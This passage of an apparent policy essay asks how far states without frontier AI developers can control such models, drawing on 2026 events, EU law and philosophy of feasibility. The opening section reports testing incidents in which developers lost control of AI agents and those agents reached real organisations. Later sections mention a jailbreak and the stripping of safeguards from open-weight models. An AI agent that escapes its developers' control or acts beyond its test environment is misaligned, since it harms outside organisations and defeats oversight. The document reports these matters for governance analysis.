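*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office sent the companies formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said that the office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced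 models around the world. The requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

Virkkunen gave some of these details in opening remarks to the scientific panel on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the panel held a special meeting that day on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

The Commission might demand information and still find that the Act does not cover what happened. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies to them.

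The Commission could reply by citing Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that the incidents qualify because the agents reached real organisations. This argument is weaker because the Act defines such testing as something a company does outside a laboratory to gather data, which does not describe an accident well.

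That argument seems respectable but far from certain to win. The exemption is broadly worded, and a court would have to explain how a company can have duties about development if the Act does not apply to development before release. One answer is that a provider already selling such models must manage the risks of its continuing work on them. On that reading, it would matter whether each agent ran on a model already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate a dangerous model once customers have it, but not during the months when its developer first learns what it can do. Other laws, such as those against hacking, would still apply.

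As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had harmed any organisation based in the EU.

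The Commission had therefore not yet opened formal proceedings or fined anyone under these rules. The delay only partly limits the Commission, because it can request documents, evaluate models and order interim measures before opening proceedings. But four months after its powers took effect, the AI Office had used only the mildest of them.

The exemption would not help the company in M's case, because the group in T used a model that was already on sale. If the company also sold the model in the EU, the Commission could ask how the company had tested it.

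### What twenty non-host jurisdictions have enacted

Few other governments have similar powers. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original legal texts, had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction, and recorded where a proper search found nothing.

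The search produced 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. Only 85 of these, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. (France and Germany are among the ten, but EU law applies there directly.)

Even the binding provisions rarely apply to the companies that build models. The United Kingdom has twelve such provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Brazil's provisions cover matters such as the use of AI in courts and elections. Outside the EU, no provider has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

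Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which six are binding and only two apply to the developer. Their findings support at most one such duty outside the EU, Article 30 of Korea's AI law. They count it as one of the two in their detailed findings, but say in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

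The study acknowledges three limits. Its sample was chosen deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the whole world. Its categories come partly from the EU's own law, which makes the EU look more complete. It also examined texts rather than behaviour. A Japanese expert consulted for the study said that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores its central bank's guidance risks its licence. Some governments therefore have more influence than their statutes suggest.

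That influence usually depends on an existing relationship with a bank, a hospital or a supplier. Japan's procurement rules require tests of AI systems that companies sell to the government. M could require similar tests of systems sold to its hospitals, because the buyers are in M even if the developer is not. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with binding duties for developers, but none had passed when the study ended. If one passes, its government will face the problem of making a foreign company comply.

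### Can a company comply in one market only?

M might not need a law of its own if the EU's rules spread, as they do in what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels Effect". A company changes its product to meet EU rules so that it can sell in Europe, then sells that version everywhere because making one version is cheaper than making two. Bradford argues that this requires the EU to have a large market, strict rules and the ability to enforce them. The rules must also concern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and the company must find it impractical to make different versions for different markets.

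The dispute over AI is mostly about the last of these conditions. Schwab and colleagues report an argument by Christoph that a company can limit its compliance to the EU much more easily under AI rules than under the EU's data protection law. To meet the data protection law, many firms rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to maintain a weaker set elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra documentation, which costs little compared with training the model.

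Iradukunda, whom they also cite, disagrees about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In this view, a company that signs the code would follow it worldwide, because the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive. Christoph concedes that some rules for frontier models may eventually require changes to the model, and that the EU could then influence practice if it specified those rules early enough.

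The two arguments are mostly about different duties, and each seems right about its own. A company can easily write a risk report for Brussels and never show it to M, but training a model to refuse to help with break-ins only when the request comes from Europe is harder. Many safeguards fall between these two cases, such as filters on user requests and identity checks on new customers. A developer can switch these on for some countries and off for others, as OpenAI did with its age checks in Italy.

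Companies do offer different versions of a product in different places when a rule is costly enough. Since 2024, Apple has let iPhone users in the EU install apps from rival app stores, as EU law requires, without offering the same choice worldwide. Companies can also keep a product out of a market. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold an upcoming AI model from the EU because of uncertainty about regulation. Neither response helps people in M much.

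### When compliance pays

A simple calculation shows why a large market gets more compliance from foreign companies than a small one. Suppose a company earns a yearly profit *V* in a market and would have to spend *C* a year to comply with its rules. If the company breaks them, there is a probability *p* that the regulator catches it and collects a fine. *F* is the amount the regulator could collect, which may be far less than the fine on paper.

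The company can comply and keep *V* − *C*, break the rules and expect to keep *V* − *pF*, or leave and earn nothing. If it cares only about profit, it complies when *C* is less than both *V* and *pF*.

The table gives invented figures for a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €1.2 billion, and the large bloc can collect all of it. M has the same 3% rule but can collect only €10 million, mainly from money that local customers owe the company.

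| | Large bloc demands a safer model | M demands a safer model | M demands a written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of complying (*C*) | €200 million | €200 million | €2 million |
| Yearly profit from the market (*V*) | €2 billion | €15 million | €15 million |
| Collectable fine (*F*) | €1.2 billion | €10 million | €10 million |
| Chance of collecting it (*p*) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected fine (*pF*) | €600 million | €5 million | €5 million |
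| Most profitable choice | Comply | Break the rule and keep selling | Comply |

M can get the report but not the safer model. Raising the fine would not help, because even if M could collect a billion euros, the company would leave rather than spend €200 million to protect a profit of €15 million. A ban would have the same result.

M would do better with allies. Suppose M and 20 similar countries demand the safer model together. Their combined market is worth €315 million a year to the company, which is more than the cost of complying. Fines alone still fail, because 21 expected fines of €5 million total only €105 million. But if there is an 80% chance that all 21 countries will shut the company out for refusing, its expected loss is €252 million, so it complies.

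A group of countries that excluded a company would be hard to hold together, since each member could gain by quietly letting the company back in. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) thinks that countries with similar interests may form clubs to harmonise their rules, but expects differing interests and high stakes to push states towards isolation.

A large bloc can also lose its advantage. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. If such threats made the bloc's regulator hesitant enough to lower *p* from 50% to 15%, the expected fine would fall to €180 million, and the company would save money by breaking the rule. The policy analyst Anton Leicht already considers EU enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

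The calculation leaves out some companies' concern for their reputation or for safety itself, and the possibility that a ban in one country will encourage others. It also counts the cost of a safer model separately for each market, but if the bloc has already made the company build one, supplying it to M costs almost nothing extra. M then gets the safeguard free, unless the company keeps a cheaper version for markets outside the bloc.

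### An attack from outside the market

If M bans the company anyway, M's hospitals, schools and businesses stop using the model. The group in T was never a customer in M, so it keeps using the model and attacks the hospitals as before. M may be worse off, because its hospitals can no longer use the model to find weaknesses in their software before the attackers do.

A ban can still protect people from harm that comes through M's own market. If the company's chatbot were giving patients dangerous medical advice, blocking it in M would keep most patients there from using it. To protect itself against the group in T, M needs the company to act outside M, such as by training the model to refuse help with break-ins or cutting off customers in T who ask for it. A country with a small market usually cannot enforce such demands.

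The EU has a better chance of enforcing its demands, but it has to choose them carefully. A stricter filter for European users would not stop criminals in T from attacking a hospital in Lyon. To protect its own hospitals, the EU would have to demand safeguards that also work in T, which would also protect M's hospitals.

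## Who held control in three events of 2026

To get safeguards that also work in T, the EU has to influence decisions that a developer and its host state usually make without it. Three events of 2026 showed how those decisions get made. In each, someone had to decide who could use a powerful model or who would learn what it had found.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports that Anthropic instead gave it to government agencies and a small group of mostly American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. These organizations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before Anthropic released it more widely.

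Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also got access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that by mid-May the institute had tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

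The European Commission was still asking to see Anthropic's model, Mythos. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 May that the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic, and that these talks were at a different stage from those with OpenAI. OpenAI had agreed to share its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office and with European governments and businesses. Among members of the European Parliament, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin demanded access to Mythos "on equal terms", and Sandro Gozi said that Europe could not rely on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own weaknesses.

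The model's danger explains why Anthropic kept it from the public, but not why the company gave British testers access and left the Commission out. Schaefer reports two possible explanations. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic wanted the best testers with the fewest leaks and the least bureaucracy, and that the British institute had a track record while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". The other is that the White House opposed giving the model to more organisations, for security reasons.

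Anthropic held control under the first explanation, and the American government did under the second. Both could be true at different times. Anthropic chose the first users in April, and OpenAI's offer suggests that the American government had no general rule in May against sharing such models with the EU. But by then Anthropic could have given the Commission access only by going against the White House, with which it had already quarrelled over military uses of its models.

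The Commission could not have compelled the company to give it access. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August, and they concern models that a company places on the EU market. A developer that keeps a model off that market probably has no obligations to the AI Office under those rules, even if the model could find flaws in the software European hospitals use. Britain's testers, who have no legal powers either, had access because the company agreed to give it.

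### The order of 12 June

In June Anthropic's newest models were Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, for selected organisations. They were the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The dispute began with a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) cites press reports that the chief executive of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, told the government about a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had tense calls with officials, including the treasury and commerce secretaries. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) adds that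 Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A senior White House official later said the government had turned to export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, Washington time, on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who work for Anthropic. That evening Anthropic announced that it was switching both models off for all its customers.

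A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department administers American export controls, which can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. The controls also cover "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Sharing such technology with a French engineer in San Francisco could therefore count as an export. Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

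The order did not cover Americans, but they lost the models too. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, and online services generally do not check their users' nationality. Many people also used the models through other companies' software, which sent requests to Anthropic automatically. To obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of everyone behind those requests. Switching the models off was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

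Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor flaws already known to experts, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and officials reportedly believed they had proof that it was serious. But nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took good tools away from defenders and that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding flaws.

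Politicians abroad reacted mainly to how sudden the shutdown was. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said: "British hospitals were piloting it. Not any more." Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who was running for president, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Neither man was speaking for his government. The order strengthened a concern that governments already had, as the Commission had proposed measures on technological sovereignty earlier in June and Canada had published an AI strategy with similar aims that week. In October, *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) still described the shutdown as increasing Europe's desire for its own AI.

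The government eased the order in stages, starting with American organizations. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department revoked the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, it seems, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that nobody outside knew what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, apparently without a formal order.

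The American government could have changed this outcome, and Anthropic could have changed it in part. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 voluntarily, customers would still have lost the model, but perhaps for less time and with some warning. Nobody abroad could have changed the outcome. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order, as Anthropic describes it, made no exception for friendly governments' testers.

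A country like M did have some control over how much the shutdown hurt. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and a hospital that had kept a second system ready could have switched to it within a day or so. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer quoted by Bracy, advised companies to start planning for models to become unavailable. A hospital without such a plan in June had a reasonable excuse, since no government had caused such a shutdown before, but it would have a weaker excuse next time.

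Europeans have been able to use Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards, since 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 remained narrow, and ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported at the time that Anthropic was working with the American government to extend it beyond a group of approved organisations. A few days later, before a NATO summit in Ankara, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was deciding which allies could use such models. It is unclear whether the AI Office has since gained access.

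### The cryptographic weaknesses

The third event was about knowledge, not access to a model. Encryption uses mathematical problems that are very hard to solve to protect bank transfers, private messages and hospital records. If someone finds an easier way to solve one of those problems, every system that relies on that problem becomes less secure, in every country at once.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which governments are adopting because quantum computers may one day break the older ones. They had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted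 it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the dates of the discoveries.

American officials had known much longer than the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in private talks going back to the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work. According to a Reuters report summarised in KIberblick's *Anthropic und OpenAI bestätigen Krypto-Funde* (2026), Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October, and Google had practically stopped its own in November. On 8 December Barrett (2026), in *NSA says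 it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA disputed claims that it had asked for a pause.

The first public warning came on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms. The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

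Britain knew more by 3 December at the latest. That day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but declined to say which algorithms it affected. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not say who had made the discovery or why the details were secret, saying those questions were "for NSA". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times named OpenAI and Anthropic the same day.

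EU governments seem to have known less. Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), citing Politico, reported on 4 December that EU countries were worried that Washington was not giving them full information. Their officials had to reassure the public without reliable facts of their own. The companies' statement a day later gave them the names but not the algorithms.

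Nobody could have prevented the weaknesses, which the companies say "have always existed", but people could control who learned about them and in what order. The companies could have told several governments at once, and the American government could have briefed Brussels as it briefed London. Both had a good reason not to, since every additional official who knows about such a flaw could leak it to somebody who would use it. But a government that does not know which algorithms are weak cannot tell which systems to replace first. That puts a health ministry with thousands of old machines and a limited budget at a disadvantage.

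The order in which governments learn of such discoveries may soon become more formal. According to KIberblick, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for industry staff who work on sensitive cryptography, limits on what ordinary customers may ask models to do, and first access for the agency to any important discovery. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of whether their own infrastructure is secure.

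Still, governments abroad had more control over the effects here than in June, because the remedy is public. Any country can adopt the post-quantum standards without asking Anthropic or the NSA. Whitehouse said the standards already protect about 70% of British internet traffic, and that Britain's 2030 deadline for its most important systems was not optional. M is in roughly the position Britain was in before WannaCry, with a known fix and a warning to use it. The main difference is that replacing cryptography takes years, while installing Microsoft's update took hospitals far less time. M could fairly plead that it had no time to finish by December 2026, though it did have reason to start.

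### Having access and having control

Somebody held control in all three events, though not always the same party, so M could not compare them to a storm. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos. The American government cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, although its order was aimed only at foreigners. In December, the companies and the government decided together what to tell everyone else.

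The US government also depended on companies for information. It learned of the jailbreak from Amazon and of the cryptographic weaknesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, which found them. If Anthropic and OpenAI had said nothing, the government might not have known that it had a decision to make. VandeHei notes that the companies secure and police themselves, which worries intelligence officials who fear that China could steal the companies' work.

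Britain had early access to Mythos and a classified briefing, which put it ahead of other non-host states, but neither gave it control. It could see a model only when Anthropic agreed, and it learned of a discovery only when the US government chose to share it. The access was still valuable, because a government that knows what a model can do has a better idea of what its hospitals must withstand. Britain is therefore somewhat more accountable than a country that nobody briefed, but only for how well it prepared. The Commission has a good excuse for not testing Mythos in May, provided it asked for access early and could have kept the model secure.

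The American government has more to explain but has disclosed little. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly, "like a secret regulatory regime". Some of those decisions may have protected hospitals in M, but neither M's citizens nor American voters can judge decisions that were not disclosed to them.

### Where the host states' control ends

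The two main host states, the United States and China, each govern only their own companies. The order of 12 June did not apply to any Chinese developer, and China could not have given Anthropic orders. When one state holds a model back, the other's companies can therefore catch up. The experts who asked the US government to lift the order wrote that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind the best American models".

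The same problem affects the reported pause in cryptography research. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back almost two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. If both figures are right, and the gap in cryptography is about the same as the general one, the pause used up nearly two-thirds of the American lead. Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Even a month's pause gives defenders time to replace weak systems, but a host state can only delay a discovery that its rival's companies are able to make.

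Open-weight models limit every state's control over how they are used, including that of the state that hosts the developer. The American government could stop people from using Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its business partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, the letter of 12 June would have done little more than stop further downloads from the company.

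The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Until then, Moonshot could have withheld them, and China's government could presumably have ordered it to.

Nobody can recall the model now. China could order Moonshot to take the files down, and the United States could forbid American websites to host them, but neither order would delete a copy on a server belonging to the group in T. The group could also retrain its copy to weaken any safeguards Moonshot built in. Governments still have a little indirect control, because large models need expensive hardware that many users have to rent, and a state can regulate the companies that rent it out. That does not help against criminals who own the hardware or rent it in a country that does not check.

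M also benefits from this. If one of its hospitals runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines, neither Washington nor Beijing can switch the model off. M's engineers can also test it as thoroughly as they like without asking the developer, which the Commission could not do with Mythos in May.

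## Whether the lack of control is the state's own doing

M can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but only if it has engineers who know how. If it has none, its ministers can truthfully say after an attack that they had no way to find out what the model could do. Critics will then ask why M never trained or hired such engineers.

Many arguments about what a state could have done become arguments about whether it caused its own lack of control. Inability excuses a state only if the state was not to blame for it, and international law makes a similar exception to the defence of force majeure. Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, notes that many philosophers think people can have duties that are not feasible for them to fulfil. One of their reasons is that people sometimes make their own duties infeasible, on purpose or through carelessness.

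A state can cause its own lack of control by giving up a power or by failing to develop the ability to use it. M might have signed a trade agreement in which it promised never to demand a software company's source code, or it might never have trained engineers. Neither is automatically M's fault. If the agreement brought M cheaper medicines, and M signed it before anybody worried about AI models, M had a decent reason for giving up that power. That reason would be weaker if M renewed the promise today, when people do worry about them.

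### Hard and soft constraints

In a 2012 article, the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish two kinds of obstacle to a political goal. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) explains and defends that article.

Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, make an outcome impossible. *Justice and Feasibility* (Gilabert, 2017) gives the example of strikers who want every worker in the country to earn more than the average wage, which no employer could grant. Soft constraints, which may be economic, political or cultural, only make an outcome less likely. A union will recruit more easily in a country that values solidarity than in one that values competition, but it could succeed in either.

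Some questions about feasibility have a yes-or-no answer, and others are a matter of degree. Gilabert warns against treating everything below some probability as infeasible, because a small chance can be worth taking. If a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, you will probably fail, but you still have to pick a card.

Most of what M "cannot" do about frontier AI is difficult rather than impossible, because the constraints are soft. H could admit M's inspectors and the company could hand over its test results, but M's market is too small to make either likely.

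The past, however, is a hard constraint. On the morning of the attack, M can't go back five years and train engineers. A soft constraint can therefore become a hard one if a state waits too long, as it did for the student who had three minutes left to write a paper. M could do very little in the week of the attack, but an inquiry that goes back ten years will find that it could have done much more.

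### Duties to become able

In *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, Lawford-Smith (2010) observes that moral philosophers usually ask what one person can do now, whereas political philosophers ask what people or groups can bring about over a longer period. For example, someone who knows no Portuguese can't speak it today, but could in a few years after taking lessons.

Gilabert argues that we can have "dynamic duties", which are duties to change our circumstances so that something becomes achievable, or more achievable, later. These duties depend on what he calls dynamic power. An agent has this power over an outcome to the extent that it can now decide whether its circumstances will change to make it more or less able to determine that outcome.

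M's defenders can therefore plead inability a second time. M is not at fault for lacking engineers if it had no way to train, hire or borrow any. But M's defenders would have to show that this was true for the whole period in which M could have acted.

Gilabert also explains why the best choice today can be a mistake. Suppose a party leader can join a governing alliance now and pass modest reforms, or stay out, build up her party and pass much deeper reforms after the next election. If joining would prevent the deeper reforms, she has a reason to stay out. M's hospitals might face a similar choice between a cheap ten-year contract with the company in H and a more expensive arrangement with two suppliers. The cheap contract is better this year, but under it M could no longer threaten to leave.

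Gilabert does not think the long-term option is always best, because the first step may lead nowhere or harm people on the way. He suggests weighing how good each path is, how likely it is to succeed, and its moral drawbacks. When nobody can estimate the probabilities and the stakes are very high, it may be best to choose the path whose worst outcome is least bad.

### Objections to dynamic feasibility

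Silva discusses several objections to this account, three of them from the philosopher David Wiens. The first is that money, technology and political will are finite, so there are hard limits behind the soft constraints. Two goals may each be feasible but not both together. Silva replies that soft constraints still exist within those limits, and that the particular agent's resources are what matter, not the world's. We can ask whether each goal is feasible by itself and consider combinations later, when deciding what to do.

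This reply preserves the distinction, but Wiens's point still matters for blame. After an attack, critics can list 20 precautions, any one of which M had the resources to take. If M had the resources for only six, it would be unfair to blame it for missing the other 14, though critics may still ask whether it chose the right six.

Wiens also finds the idea of dynamic feasibility incoherent. If M could acquire an ability by taking a series of steps, he would say that the outcome is already feasible by a complicated route. Silva answers with same-sex marriage in the United States, where support rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, partly because younger generations replaced older ones. He says that legalisation was not highly feasible in the 1980s but became so later. The example shows that feasibility changes, but it gives weak support to a duty to change it, since generations replace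 one another whatever anybody does. Gilabert answers more simply that the dispute is about words. M had the same steps to take whether we say that it could become able to test models or that it was already able to by a long route.

The third objection, which Wiens shares with David Miller, is that we cannot know whether later governments will finish what we start. Silva agrees about plans that take centuries, but not about those that take decades. Legislators can pass "sunrise" laws, which come into force many years later, when opposition may have weakened. In 2017, for example, France announced that it would ban sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2040.

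In 2021 M's ministers could hardly have known what an AI model would be able to do to a hospital network in 2026, because AI is hard to predict even five years ahead. But they did not need to know, since protected backups help against many kinds of attack. Gilabert adds that ignorance is a soft constraint, which we may have a duty to overcome.

The philosopher Zofia Stemplowska raises a different problem. If only hard constraints make something strictly infeasible, a person with no medical training can perform open-heart surgery, because no law of nature rules out a lucky success. Silva replies that the account concerns what people can do intentionally, which generally requires skill and an opportunity to use it. This reply helps M, because the chance that an untrained official might have stumbled on a dangerous flaw in the model does not show that M was able to find it.

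### Learning to test models

Britain has done more than most non-host states to overcome its ignorance. It founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. By mid-2026 the institute had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

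The institute has achieved a lot with this money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and has attracted top technical staff even though companies pay more. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

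But the institute still needs the companies' permission to test their models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes reports in September that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute is treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Britain has removed one soft constraint, its lack of expertise, but it still has no right to see the models, which is another.

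Few small countries could copy the institute. It costs just under £1 a year for each person in Britain. At that rate, a country of five million people would spend less than £5 million a year, but it would need about as many specialists to test a model as a large country does.

Such a country could share an institute with its neighbours, or begin with open-weight models and the testing software that the British institute gives away. It could also join the international network of AI testing bodies, as Kenya has. Schwab and colleagues relay a warning that in such partnerships the richer side tends to set the agenda and choose the methods. If M is small, it has a good excuse for having no institute of its own, but a much weaker one for employing nobody who can understand another country's test results.

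### Filling gaps in domestic law

Britain could give its institute a right of access by passing a law. In a September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's approach, including no statutory powers over model access, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous activity.

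A law of this kind costs little, but a company that now shares its models willingly might start sharing only what the law requires, and the American government might object. Britain doesn't have these powers yet, so it can't show any gain from them.

Schwab and colleagues argue that each state can close many such gaps now on its own, without first agreeing with others on which AI capabilities to forbid. Some laws lack only one element. In 2023, for example, Dubai's financial free zone banned certain commercial uses of AI systems unless they met set conditions, and in 2026 it added the certification scheme those conditions required. States could also close gaps in incident reporting, since only three provisions across the twenty jurisdictions set both a deadline for reporting and a consequence for missing it.

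M could require its own hospitals to report attacks that involve AI, since its health regulator already supervises them. The duty would need careful wording because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, a reporting duty borrowed from another area of law applies only to the events that area covers. For example, a duty to report leaked patient records would not apply to an attack that shut down scanners but leaked nothing. M could also share its reports with the EU's AI Office, which has the power to question the developer. Almost any state with a working legislature could do this.

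### Is it worth regulating developers from outside?

Anton Leicht doubts that the EU can enforce its rules against frontier developers. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that non-host states should stop trying to influence how companies build their models, because their attempts don't work and do some harm. A developer can ask the American government for help when a foreign rule becomes a real burden. Europe's data protection rules took hold while few leading politicians were paying attention, but AI is now too prominent to escape their notice.

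Leicht thinks a country harms itself by wasting its limited bargaining power with the United States on rules that mostly benefit the rest of the world. He wants governments to prepare for misuse, because criminals will see rich countries with weak defences as good targets. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

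Schwab and colleagues reply that non-host states have mostly "already made the pivot that Leicht recommends". Most of these states' laws concern how people use AI, not how companies build it. Schwab and colleagues think these states still lack a link between testing and consequences, since almost none of their testing bodies can act on what they find.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Leicht makes a strong case against a law ordering the company in H to retrain its model, especially if M passes it alone. The same objections hardly apply to a reporting duty for M's own hospitals, which gives Washington nothing to retaliate against. The two sides disagree mainly over whether a testing body should have power over foreign developers. The EU has that power but has so far used it only to request information, so it is too early to say which side is right.

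If Leicht is right, M has an excuse for never having tried to regulate the company, but less excuse for weak hospital defences, because he thinks it should have put its effort there.

### Acting with other states

M could achieve some things only with other countries. For example, together they could make the company accept outside testing by refusing to buy from it. Collins argues that agents who can succeed only together have a duty to form a group that can act.

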